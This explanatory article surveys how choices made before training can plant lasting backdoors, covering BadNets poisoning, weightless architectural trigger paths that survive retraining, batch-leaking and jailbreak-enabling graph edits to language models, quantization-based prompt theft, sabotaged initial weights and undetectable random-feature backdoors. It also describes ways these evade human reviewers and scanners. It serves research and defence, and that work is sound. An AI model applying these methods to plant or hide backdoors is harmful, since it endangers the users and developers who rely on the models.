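# Inductive bias as an attack surface: how choices made before training can plant lasting behaviour in a model

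## What is inductive bias, and how could someone attack through it?

Inductive bias is whatever leads a learning system to one solution rather than others that fit its training data equally well. Every machine-learning system has some, because a finite set of examples doesn't determine how to handle a case outside the set. In a neural network, the kind of system behind today's language models and image classifiers, much of the bias comes from decisions made before training, such as the network's layout, the random numbers it starts from, and the order of the training examples. People make these decisions or leave them to software defaults. The security question is whether someone who controls one of these decisions can give the finished model a planted behaviour, meaning one that an attacker deliberately caused, and whether that behaviour lasts when other people train the model further.

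The usual definition of inductive bias comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 described bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond agreement with the examples. Gordon and desJardins quote this definition in their survey of the field and then broaden it. Mitchell argued that learners need a bias because the training examples can't determine which rule to choose among all those that agree with them. He called this set of rules the version space. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) adds that at least one rule in the version space gets every new case wrong, so having a bias doesn't guarantee that a learner will do well. If the version space is that large, it will usually also contain a rule an attacker would like, which is right on everything a buyer will test and wrong in a place the attacker chooses.

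### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose the training data are two points, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The line y = x and the curve y = x² both pass through them, but at x = 2 the line gives 2 and the curve gives 4. The two points don't determine which answer is right. A learner that can only draw straight lines will answer 2, and that restriction is its inductive bias.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) showed that the same thing happens in real networks. They trained 270 small Transformers, the network design behind most language models, to read a string of up to 40 brackets and answer true or false. Two rules fit the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening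 ones. Half of the million training strings satisfied both rules and the other half satisfied neither. The rules disagree only on strings absent from training, such as ")(", which is true by counting but false by nesting.

All 270 networks scored at least 99% on held-out strings like those in training. On 1,000 strings like ")(" they split into groups, most of them following either counting or nesting. One-layer networks never learned nesting, and two-layer networks learned it more readily than three-layer ones. Weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, made two-layer networks more likely to learn nesting and the others more likely to learn counting. The random seed also affected which rule the deeper networks learned.

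A small third group of networks judged the unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. They did not use this shortcut on familiar strings, where it would have got half of the false ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks picked up the shortcut early in training and learned to suppress it only on the kind of data they kept seeing. Nobody planted this behaviour, but it is what an attacker would want, because the network answers normally on every ordinary test and follows a different rule elsewhere.

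Training tends to find simple rules, which makes the outcome somewhat predictable, but the simplest rule may still be the wrong one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this tendency, called simplicity bias, in stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure that nudges the weights after each small batch of examples. In an example from *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a rule that only looks up two particular strings agrees with the intended rule on every binary string of up to four symbols but fails on longer ones. Li and colleagues also found that which rule counts as simplest depends on settings such as depth, so whoever controls the settings has some leverage. Bracket puzzles with two tidy answers probably exaggerate that leverage, and Li and colleagues caution that larger models show less of this random variation, though they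 still show some.

### The steps in making a model

A developer begins building a model by writing code for its architecture, the fixed layout of operations and connections. The architecture determines what the network can compute, but not the values of its weights, the numbers that training will adjust. The developer's own engineers normally choose the architecture, but few of them design it from scratch. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) points out that practitioners very often copy model definitions from open-source projects, and that several slightly different versions of standard designs such as ResNet circulate.

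The next step, initialization, gives the weights their starting values. A random number generator draws these values, and a single number, the seed, determines what it draws. Training on the same data can lead to different solutions from different starting values. Whoever launches the run picks the seed, often by accepting a default, and rarely has a reason to look at it again.

The same seed often also sets the data order, the sequence in which the model receives training examples. It does so in the public collection of training runs used in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). Order matters because each batch changes the weights a little, so the thousandth batch acts on a network that the first 999 have already shaped. The data-loading code determines the order, so the people who maintain that code control it.

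These random choices matter somewhat even when nobody is attacking. According to *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), changing only the initial weights or only the data order leaves recognisable patterns in a model's output, which fade as training goes on. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) varied the two separately in small models and found hints that order has the larger effect. By contrast, *PolyPythias* (2025), which compares ten seeds at each of five model sizes, reports that training is largely stable across seeds. Chang and colleagues found that models from separate training runs on the same data still have different weak spots in what they refuse after the same safety training, and that rerunning a seed does not reproduce those weak spots.

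Chance affects how a model turns out, but an attacker has to know in advance which way a choice will tilt the result. Searching for a random seed that produces the desired behaviour looks like a poor method if the same seed gives a different model next time, unless the attacker also runs the training and can discard the failed models.

Pretraining comes next and takes the longest. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. The developer's main choice is the pretraining mixture, which covers the sources, their proportions and the filtering applied to them. Strangers wrote most of the text, and nobody can read all of it. The resulting model can continue a text, but much of its behaviour as an assistant is still undetermined.

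Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by preference training on judgements about which of two answers is better, and often by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Randomness affects the result here too. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports moderate shifts in a model's measured cognitive biases when only the fine-tuning seed changes. A company that post-trains a model may well have downloaded it from the company that pretrained it. Post-training doesn't settle behaviour that its examples don't touch, and if a behaviour never appears during post-training, there is nothing obvious to correct.

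An attacker's role determines which steps of building a model they can change. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *SoK* that someone who supplies only data cannot alter a model's settings, but someone who supplies the model could alter its architecture. In their lecture notes *Backdoors in ML Models*, Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) define the attacker most broadly, as someone who may change the training data, the training algorithm, the finished model, or the randomness used in training. They note that reordering the data may be enough to make a model perform badly.

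### Backdoors, and the BadNets baseline

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. Authors use these terms differently. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, count backdoor attacks as one branch of poisoning, while Bober-Irizar and colleagues reserve "poisoning" for attacks that aim at one specific image. It is clearest to treat poisoning as a method and a backdoor as a result, because poisoning can do harm without a trigger and an attacker can install a backdoor without tampering with the training data.

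Most of this work refers back to an experiment in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). In its scenario, a customer pays someone else to train an image classifier. The customer specifies the architecture and accepts the trained weights if the model does well enough on images kept aside for testing. A dishonest trainer would ideally add a second network to detect the backdoor's trigger, but the customer would notice the extra parts, so the backdoor has to fit into the weights of the network the customer asked for.

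Gu and colleagues planted the backdoor by poisoning the training data. They copied some of the training images, drew the trigger on the copies, gave them the label the attacker wanted, added them to the training set, and trained as usual. On handwritten digits, the trigger was one bright pixel or a small pattern in a corner that is otherwise always dark. When they used the single pixel to make the network read one chosen digit as another, the error rate on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained without the poisoned images, and at most 0.09% of the triggered images failed to get the attacker's label.

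These two measurements have standard names. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, trigger-free inputs that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. If *M* is the model, *x* an input with correct label *y*, *τ*(*x*) the same input with the trigger added, and *t* the attacker's chosen output, then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[M(x) = y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[M(\tau(x)) = t].$$

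An attacker wants both accuracy on ordinary inputs and the attack success rate on triggered inputs to be high, since the buyer can measure only the accuracy on ordinary inputs. Some attacks try to make the model fail without aiming for a particular wrong output. For those, researchers report accuracy on triggered inputs, where lower accuracy means a more successful attack. They need to compare it with the accuracy of a model that wasn't attacked, because a sticker or a patch of odd pixels can cause some errors in that model too.

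Gu and colleagues then tested backdoors on American traffic signs, using a trigger about the size of a Post-it note. Depending on the picture on the note, the backdoored models read between 90% and 94% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. When the trigger was a yellow Post-it stuck on a real stop sign near their office, the model classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. The backdoored models' average accuracy on signs without the trigger stayed between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for the model without a backdoor. But with a picture of a bomb as the trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a customer who checked each class separately might have caught.

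The paper's last experiment tested whether the backdoor would survive when the model was adapted to a new task. A second user downloads the model trained on American signs and adapts it to Swedish signs, using only clean images. The adapted model scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, a gap of about 13 points. The paper's headline figure of a 25% drop comes from a stronger version of the attack, in which the attacker first multiplied the input weights of the neurons that respond to the trigger by 20. This also lowered accuracy on clean images to 68.3%.

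A bigger catch is that the Swedish user retrained only the last three layers. The earlier layers, including the one where Gu and colleagues had found the trigger-detecting neurons, stayed exactly as the attacker delivered them, so it isn't very surprising that those neurons still detected the trigger.

### Three tests of persistence

A planted behaviour is persistent if it survives a stated kind and amount of later training. Bober-Irizar and colleagues describe three situations that form a good scale for persistence. In the mildest, the user runs the model as delivered and checks only that it performs well. In the next, the user fine-tunes the model, continuing to train the delivered weights on new data. In the harshest, the user keeps the architecture but discards the weights and retrains from random values on a new dataset.

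They tested a BadNets-style backdoor in all three ways. As delivered, the backdoored model classified 81.2% of ordinary test images correctly but only 10.1% of triggered ones, about the same as guessing among ten classes. For a model without a backdoor, the trigger lowered accuracy only from 81.4% to 77.8%. In the fine-tuning test, the attacker trained the model on German traffic signs and the user adapted it to a much smaller set of Belgian ones. The backdoor faded gradually during fine-tuning. After retraining from scratch on photographs of faces, the trigger had no more effect than on a model that never had a backdoor.

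They also ran a second attack, in which the attacker edits a trained network's weights by hand. This attack also worked when the model was delivered, reducing accuracy on triggered inputs to 19.6%, but a single pass of training on the Belgian data removed it. Only their own attack, which hides the backdoor in the architecture, still worked in all three tests.

A BadNets backdoor survived in Gu and colleagues' experiment, where the Swedish user retrained three layers. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that it faded under fine-tuning and vanished under retraining from scratch. These findings don't conflict, because they describe different kinds of later training. The term "fine-tuning" also varies between papers. Cinà and colleagues use it for training a new classifier on top of frozen features, as the Swedish user did, while Bober-Irizar and colleagues use it for updating the delivered model's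 weights. The claim that a backdoor "cannot be removed" is therefore meaningful only if it specifies which weights the later training changes, on what data, and for how long.

Whether an attack survives also depends on what the later trainer keeps. Retraining from scratch destroys anything stored only in the old weights, but it doesn't help against a poisoned dataset or tampered code if the new run reuses them. The face photographs in the third test were new, so they contained none of the attacker's examples. A developer who restarts a failed run with the same files is much less protected. Retraining a large language model from scratch is far too expensive for most users, so it usually matters more whether an attack survives fine-tuning.

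### A strict sense and a loose one

In the strict sense, an attacker exploits inductive bias by choosing an architecture, starting weights or an order of training examples that makes a model learn harmful behaviour from genuine, correctly labelled data. *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023) similarly defines an inductive bias as something that favours one solution over another "independent of the observed data". Bober-Irizar and colleagues describe their architectural attack as a backdoor hidden in the inductive bias, and they cite earlier work in which the attacker supplies harmless data in a chosen order.

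BadNets falls outside that definition. The network learns the backdoor from poisoned images that pair the trigger with the wrong label, just as it would learn any other association. Calling this an attack on inductive bias is a looser use of the term. The distinction affects where a defender has to look. A careful enough search of the BadNets training set would turn up stop signs with stickers and the wrong labels, but a strict attack leaves nothing to find in the training data.

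The line between inductive bias and training data is not perfectly sharp. An attacker who changes only the proportions of a pretraining mixture adds no false documents but still changes the data the model is trained on. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) even counts data augmentation, the practice of adding rotated or distorted copies of training images, as a sort of inductive bias.

The two senses are also worth keeping together because each stage of training starts from the weights the previous stage produced. If poisoned data directly teaches a model something during pretraining, the resulting weights can bias what the model learns from clean examples in post-training. The following sections cover both senses and mark each attack as strict or loose.

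## Can a network's architecture carry a backdoor through retraining from scratch?

An architecture can carry a backdoor through retraining from scratch, at least in small image classifiers. Retraining replaces a network's weights but keeps its architecture, including any operations that have no weights. If an attacker builds a backdoor entirely from such operations, it survives retraining. Anyone who trains a model from the altered architecture gets the backdoor, even if their data is clean, so this is an attack on inductive bias in the strict sense.

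### A path that training can't adjust

Bober-Irizar and colleagues began with AlexNet, an early image classifier whose first layers pick out visual features and whose last layers use those features to choose a class. They added a second path that carries the raw image past the feature layers and rejoins the network just before the last layers. A trigger detector on this path performs a fixed calculation that gives roughly zero for ordinary images and a very large number for images containing a small black-and-white checkerboard. The network adds the result to its features. This has almost no effect on ordinary images, but when the checkerboard is present, the added number is so much larger than the features that the last layers give a useless answer.

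The detector has to work on the raw image, because the attacker can't know what the trigger will look like after it passes through layers the victim hasn't trained yet.

A toy network with two learned weights, *w* and *u*, shows why training leaves the path alone. Let its output be

$$\hat{y} = wx + up + D,$$

where *x* is an ordinary feature of the input, *p* is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and *D* is the detector's output, which is 100 with the trigger and 0 without. Training can change *w* and *u* but not *D*. If *y* is the right answer and training minimises the squared error, the gradients that determine how each weight changes are

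$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}(\hat{y}-y)^2 = 2x(\hat{y}-y), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial u}(\hat{y}-y)^2 = 2p(\hat{y}-y).$$

On a clean example with *x* = 2 and *y* = 6, starting from *w* = 1 and *u* = 0, the network outputs 2, which is 4 too low, so the gradient for *w* is −16. With a step size of 0.1, *w* rises to 2.6. A network without the detector would take the same step, because *D* contributes nothing. The gradient for *u* is zero because *p* is zero. Training settles at *w* = 3, where the error is zero. If the attacker then adds the trigger, the output jumps from 6 to 106, and no training example produced an error that could have corrected this.

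The attack fails if the detector often fires by accident. Suppose the trigger is a white patch, and some ordinary training images contain one. On those images the trained toy network would output 106 instead of 6. The gradient for *u* would be 200, and training would lower *u* until it reached −100 and cancelled the detector. The network's output would then be correct with or without the patch.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues first built a detector that looked for a three-by-three block of white pixels. Ordinary pictures sometimes contain such a block, and they report that in some designs the weights learned a copy of the backdoor's signal and subtracted it. Their second detector responds only to very bright and very dark pixels within the same tiny area. With it, the networks were more accurate on ordinary images and no better than chance on triggered ones.

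### What survived in the image tests

The table gives their results for a model that the user runs as delivered. The task is to classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, so random guessing is right about 10% of the time.

| Attack | Where the backdoor is | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.4% | 77.8% |
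| BadNets | Weights, through poisoned data | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Hand-edited weights | Weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural | Fixed path | 80.2% | 10.0% |

These figures show only that the architectural backdoor is about as effective as BadNets. They also overstate typical performance, because each row is the best of 50 training runs. Choosing the best run is fair when the attacker trains the model and can discard the failures, but an attacker who supplies only the architecture has to accept the result of the victim's single run.

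The traffic-sign and face tests are better evidence about persistence. The architectural backdoor survived fine-tuning on Belgian traffic signs, which weakened the two weight-based backdoors. Accuracy on triggered signs varied slightly during fine-tuning because the network assigned them all to one class, and that class occasionally changed.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues ran the retraining test on faces of 12 celebrities and repeated the retraining 50 times, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky run. With the architectural backdoor, the trigger cut accuracy to about an eighth of its normal level, roughly what guessing would give. The backdoor also modestly reduced accuracy on faces without the trigger.

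One of the retrained networks classified every face with the trigger as Will Smith. The attacker couldn't have chosen that result, because the detector's signal affects all the classes in the same way and the victim's own weights determine which class the network outputs. An attacker can use this version of the attack to make a face-recognition system fail, but not to have an intruder recognized as a particular employee.

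### Detectors for any trigger

The original design worked only with a checkerboard pattern, fired only some of the time and could lose its effect during training. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) removed most of these limits. The paper shows how an attacker can build a detector for any chosen pattern out of logic gates. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, and NAND gates can be combined to carry out any yes-or-no rule. The ordinary arithmetic inside a neural network can imitate a NAND gate without any weights.

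A detector built this way can output exactly zero on every ordinary input, in which case the toy calculation holds exactly. Langford and colleagues trained backdoored and clean networks from the same random seed, with every other source of randomness switched off. The final weights were identical bit for bit, so a defender could not detect the backdoor by examining only the weights.

They also give a proof of persistence. Let *f* be the honest network and let *d*(*x*) be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The backdoored network computes

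$$f^*(x) = f(x)\,(1 - d(x)).$$

When the trigger is present, the output is zero for every class whatever the weights, so the gradient is zero too. This backdoor is stronger than the additive version, which a defender who knew the trigger could have removed by training the network on triggered images with the correct labels. Here those images would contribute nothing to training. The proof assumes that the user leaves the network's definition unchanged and feeds the input to the detector in the form the attacker expected.

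Langford and colleagues sort architectural backdoors into twelve types, based on three choices. The trigger detector can use stored constants or only ordinary operations. Its signal can travel on a separate path, through the network's normal computation, or in and out of that computation at several points. The attacker can aim for a chosen class or for any error. All twelve types reached a 100% attack success rate on CIFAR-10 with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images, but some are more practical than others. Using a separate path to force a chosen class took as few as seven extra lines of code and about 5% to 6% more running time. One of the other types needed over 100 lines and made the network more than 100 times slower.

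### Architectures that are merely easier to attack

An architecture could also favour an attacker without containing a detector. *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2022) searched a space of 15,625 small designs made only of standard parts. The search looked for designs in which a second network, the trigger generator, could easily learn to alter images so that the classifier puts them in the attacker's class. The generator alters each image differently.

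The researchers trained a generator against one copy of the chosen design, then gave the classifier new random weights and retrained it on clean CIFAR-10 images. The old generator still succeeded on 64.6% of images. The success rate was 31.2% with ResNet18, a widely used design, and 39.7% and 45.0% with two designs picked at random. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gap was smaller, with rates of 49.5% for the chosen design and 44.4% for ResNet18.

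The term "backdoor" is a bit loose here, because much of the effect is the ordinary fragility of image classifiers. A generator trained against an unmodified ResNet18 fooled it 59.7% of the time before retraining. The search seems to have made this common weakness worse and more consistent across training runs. But the graph contains no suspicious branch for a reviewer to find, and when Pang and colleagues poisoned just 0.01% of the images used for fine-tuning, the attack's success rate rose to about 100%.

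Bober-Irizar and colleagues had also tried an automated search, using one fixed trigger for all images, with almost no success. A few passes of fine-tuning removed every backdoor they found, except those whose triggers used impossible pixel values. They blamed an overly simple search space. Pang and colleagues got better results, probably in large part because they let the trigger vary from image to image.

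### Would a developer notice?

Anyone who reads the model definition closely enough can see a separate path. Langford and colleagues tested how well people do this, with 11 participants from a university computer science department, about half of them undergraduates. In the first part, participants who hadn't been warned about backdoors spent a minute on each of two model definitions and chose the one they preferred. Six of the pairings included one model with a backdoor and one without, and participants chose the backdoored model 12 times out of 36, or 33%. They mostly chose based on coding style, simplicity and familiarity, and nobody preferred a model because of its backdoor. The rate ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the pair.

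In the second part, participants knew that there might be a backdoor and had two minutes to find it. They found it in 11 of the 30 cases where there was one (37%), according to the counts for each backdoored model. The paper's text gives 10 successes in 55 cases, but 25 of those cases involved models without a backdoor. Eight of the 11 successes came from two of the six backdoored models. On the other four, participants found the backdoor in 3 of 19 cases. They also suspected something harmless in 40% of the models without a backdoor that they looked at. Overall, what they suspected most often was a standard routine for downloading pretrained weights.

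Langford and colleagues describe these results as anecdotal because the sample was small. A security reviewer would also take much longer than two minutes. The study is fair evidence that casual readers miss these backdoors, and most copied code is only read casually.

Software can make the search more systematic, but simple rules miss some backdoors. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture with a direct link from the raw input to the output. That rule would miss one backdoor in the user study, because its detector works on the network's output scores and fires when an image has something in common with three particular classes. Only one participant in eight found it. Banning suspicious operations would also do little, since Langford and colleagues found 1,067 exact ways to build a NAND gate from four standard operations. Some popular tools for drawing a network show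 only the parts that have weights, so a fixed path doesn't appear in the diagram.

Langford and colleagues advise tracing the data only from places where an attacker could interpret it without knowing the weights. These are the raw input, the final output and any features from a frozen, publicly known model. A typical network has few such places, so this is manageable. In January 2024, the researchers also gave the six backdoored definitions from the user study to two chatbots. GPT-3.5 missed nearly all the backdoors, while Google's Bard identified about half and did better than the human participants. Both chatbots are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence of what an automated reviewer could do now.

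A defender can also disrupt a backdoor without finding it. Langford and colleagues added one small trainable layer before the model and another after it. The first layer changes the pixel values, so the attacker's trigger no longer reaches the backdoor's detector in the expected form. This stopped their backdoors from working and reduced accuracy only slightly. The backdoor remains in the model, but the attacker no longer knows what input would activate it.

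### Language models and leaks between users

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small image classifiers. Researchers have since put similar backdoors into language models, and some of these threaten people other than the one who typed the trigger. A server often runs several users' requests through a model together, as a batch, to use its hardware efficiently, but each user's answer should depend only on their own request.

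Some architectures that were not designed as attacks already let one user's input affect another user's output. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each piece of text to one or more sub-networks. In some versions, each sub-network accepts only a limited number of pieces per batch, so one user's text can displace another's. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) demonstrated this effect in a toy setting. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) showed that an attacker could exploit one type of routing to recover a victim's entire prompt.

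In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's computation graph, the file that lists its operations and connections, so that a trigger in the attacker's request makes the model copy data from one user's place in the batch to another's. The attacker can receive the victim's answer or replace it. They ran no experiments on these two attacks, because direct copying works every time once the trigger fires.

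They did test a less predictable attack, which steers the model towards a chosen kind of answer, on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. One aim was to make the model repeat the victim's prompt, which copying alone can't recover. With the best layer, this worked in 88% to 100% of trials, compared with 5% to 8% for the unaltered models. With a bad layer, it worked only 7% of the time on one model, but an attacker can try every layer in advance. Targeting a particular person is harder, because the attacker doesn't control whose requests share a batch.

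Küchler and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives a full retraining, and it probably wouldn't work afterwards without repair. The copying operations would remain because they have no weights. But the detector recognises the trigger by comparing the model's internal values with a number measured in the trained model. New weights would change those values, so the detector could no longer reliably switch on the copying.

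Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (*ShadowLogic*, 2025) altered the graphs of two small language models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B, so that a trigger phrase raised the attack success rate on harmful requests from 0% to 62% and 70%, respectively. They did not test whether the backdoor survives later training. They think it is plausible because of an experiment that Ring and Divyanshu (*Persistent Backdoors*, 2025) ran on an image model for the security company HiddenLayer.

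In that experiment, a small network had to detect whether a picture contained a person, and the trigger was a red square meant to make it miss the person. A backdoor in the graph worked on every triggered image both before and after fine-tuning on clean data. The success rate of a backdoor trained into the weights fell from 73.8% to 35.7% after fine-tuning, no better than the 36.2% of triggered images that the original model got wrong. The result is believable and fits the earlier work on traffic signs. But HiddenLayer has a commercial interest in it, because it sells a scanner for this kind of backdoor, and Ring and Divyanshu only fine-tuned the model and did not retrain it from scratch.

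The language-model experiments show that an altered graph can do serious harm, but they do not show whether the harm would survive retraining. They also fit the idea of inductive bias only loosely, because an attacker who edits a finished model changes what it computes but had no influence on what it learned.

### Proving that users' data can't mix

Leaks within a batch have one advantage for the defender, which is that a program can check for them without knowing the trigger. Küchler and colleagues wrote a checker that gives each user's input a number as a label and follows the labels through every operation in the graph. For each value it records only the smallest and largest label that could have influenced it. When an operation combines two values with labels (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the result gets

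$$(a,b) \star (c,d) = (\min(a,c),\ \max(b,d)).$$

Combining two values from user 1 gives the label (1, 1), but combining a value from user 1 with one from user 2 gives (1, 2). Further mixing can't turn (1, 2) back into a single-user label, since the minimum never rises and the maximum never falls. The model's weights belong to no user and carry a neutral label. If every number in user 1's output still has the label (1, 1), no other user's input can have affected that output.

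They ran the checker on 1,680 model files from the public repository Hugging Face. It proved 361 safe and found leaks in 269, taking less than 30 minutes for even the most complex models. It reached neither result for the other 1,050. The checker requires the size of every array in the graph and a rule for every operation, which rules out many models. Each proof also covers only one set of input sizes, so a backdoor that activates at a different size could go undetected unless the defender checks every size in use.

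The checker detects only leaks of one user's data into another's. It would pass the backdoors built by Bober-Irizar and colleagues and by Langford and colleagues, because their triggers corrupt only the answer to the input that contains them. The proof assumes that the compiler, which turns the graph into machine instructions, adds nothing that is not in the graph.

The 269 leaks all had an innocent cause, a technique called dynamic quantization. To save memory and time, the software rounds a model's internal values to a small number of levels, which it sets from the values present. With 256 levels, the gap between neighbouring levels is

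$$\alpha = \frac{\max - \min}{255}.$$

If the software takes the maximum and minimum over the whole batch, one user's request affects how everyone else's values are rounded. Suppose the attacker's values run from 0 to 2.55, which gives a gap of 0.01 between rounding levels. A single value of 25.5 in the victim's request would widen the gap to 0.1 and slightly change the attacker's output.

Küchler and colleagues thought this leak might be hard to exploit. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Quantamination*, then exploited it on three small language models, with 1 to 135 million parameters and two users per batch. The attacker tries possible words until one disturbs the output in the same way as the victim's text did. Runs that finished within four hours recovered at least 99.6% of the victim's tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Most runs finished when the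 text was similar to the model's training data. For a model trained only on children's stories, just 12 of 100 runs on encyclopedia text and 8 of 100 on news finished in time.

A commercial service would be a harder target. When Foerster and colleagues sent the same prompt 20 times to a hosted Llama model, with random sampling supposedly switched off, the output probabilities still varied, which could hide the signal. A simple fix is for the software to set the rounding levels separately for each token, which removes the leak. Many language-model servers already do this, but Foerster and colleagues found that rounding over the whole batch was still the default for some settings in vLLM, ONNX Runtime and PyTorch, which are all widely used.

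### Getting a victim to use the altered architecture

These planted backdoors work only if the victim adopts the attacker's version of the architecture. Someone who writes the definition from scratch, or takes it from an honest source and checks that it hasn't changed, avoids this attack. Schulz and colleagues recommend computing a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the whole graph and comparing it with a public register of trusted models. Checking only the weights would miss a change to the architecture. But a matching hash shows only that the file is the one its publisher released, so it doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker.

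Küchler and colleagues expect the main danger to come from third parties who convert a well-known model to another format or fine-tune it, and upload the result. They consider rogue employees at leading AI companies less likely to succeed, because coworkers review code there. Their guess is reasonable, but there is little evidence from real incidents to test it against.

The closest thing to such evidence comes from Guardian, a commercial scanner made by Protect AI. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, report that it had examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and flagged about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues of all kinds. Some flags were for graphs that resemble architectural backdoors, including one in a publicly available model called SoccerTwos. Nobody had publicly shown that any of the suspicious branches could be triggered,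 so Childress and colleagues treat them only as suspicions.

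## Can a backdoor be hidden in the random starting weights?

An attacker can hide a backdoor in a network's random starting weights if training leaves those weights alone. The proofs don't settle whether such a backdoor would survive in an ordinary network, where training adjusts every layer. It is easier to use the starting weights to make a network learn badly. Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019), in *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, did this to image classifiers by rearranging their starting weights, and the networks took longer to learn or were inaccurate after training.

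The attack targets networks that use ReLU, where a unit passes on a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. The attacker gathers the first layer's negative weights onto one group of units. Pixel brightness is never negative, so those units almost always output zero. In the second layer, the attacker puts negative weights on connections from the units that are still active and positive weights on connections from the units that output zero. Suppose one first-layer unit outputs 0 and another outputs 3, and a second-layer unit weights them by +1 and −1. Its total is −3, so it outputs zero too. A unit stuck at zero has a zero gradient, so training can't reactivate it.

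A network that learned nothing would make its owner suspicious, so Grosse and colleagues shifted the pattern slightly to keep a few units active. This cut accuracy from over 90% to slightly over 50% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, and from 65% to about 50% on CIFAR-10. A cruder version, which changed how many weights went into each group, gave the attacker little control. Fully connected networks either failed completely or reached normal accuracy after longer training.

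The attacker doesn't need to know the training data. The rearranged weights have the same average and spread as before, so checking those figures wouldn't reveal the attack, but comparing the rows of the weight matrix would. Few people seem to make that comparison. Grosse and colleagues read the replies to 115 relevant forum questions about failing networks and found only four cases in which the advice could have exposed the attack.

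This attacks inductive bias in the strict sense, since the data stay clean, but it doesn't plant a backdoor, because there is no trigger and the attacker can't choose which mistakes the network makes. Starting weights can affect security even when nobody has tampered with them. In *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025) compared ways of drawing starting weights for networks that process graphs, and found gaps of up to 50% in how well the trained models withstood attacks.

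### Tampering with the random number generator

To plant a chosen behaviour, an attacker needs starting weights with a hidden pattern that only they can exploit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) how to create such a pattern by tampering only with the random number generator. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. Even if the company uses the bank's data and chosen algorithm, it can still deliver a backdoored model.

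The algorithm has to be one that learns from random features. In the main version, called random Fourier features, the first layer turns an input *x* into many numbers of the form

$$\phi(x) = \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g, x\rangle + b)\big),$$

where *g* is a list of random weights, *b* is a random shift, and ⟨*g*, *x*⟩ means multiplying each input value by its weight and adding the results. Training never changes *g* or *b*. It only learns how much weight to give each feature in a final sum, and the sign of that sum is the model's decision.

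An honest trainer draws *g* from a normal distribution. The attacker first picks a secret key *k* and then draws each *g* from a distribution that looks normal, except that ⟨*g*, *k*⟩ always falls very close to a half-integer such as 3.5. Adding the key to an input then shifts each cosine by some whole number of cycles plus half a cycle, which reverses its sign:

$$\phi(x + k) \approx -\phi(x).$$

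If ⟨*g*, *x*⟩ + *b* is 0.1, the feature is cos(36°) ≈ 0.81. Adding 3.5 to that 0.1 changes the feature to cos(1,296°) ≈ −0.81. Every feature changes sign, so the final sum does too, and a refusal becomes an approval. This works whatever weights training produced, as long as the original decision wasn't too close to the borderline. The key can be sparse, so the owner needs to alter only a small share of the values in a large input.

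The bank could demand proof that the company ran the right algorithm on the right data, but that proof would be valid even with the backdoor in place. The bank would also have to check the source of the random numbers. The backdoor has one practical weakness. Because the same key works on every input, anyone who obtains both the original and changed versions of an application can subtract one from the other to find the key, then use it themselves.

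### What "undetectable" means

Suppose a test *T* examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. Its advantage is

$$\big|\Pr[T(\text{backdoored model}) = 1] - \Pr[T(\text{honest model}) = 1]\big|.$$

A test that flags 30% of backdoored models and 30% of honest ones has no advantage, so its result is worthless.

A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and an advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over every fixed power of that size. Statistical undetectability also covers tests with unlimited computing time. It requires the total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models, which is the largest advantage any test could have, to approach zero as the models grow.

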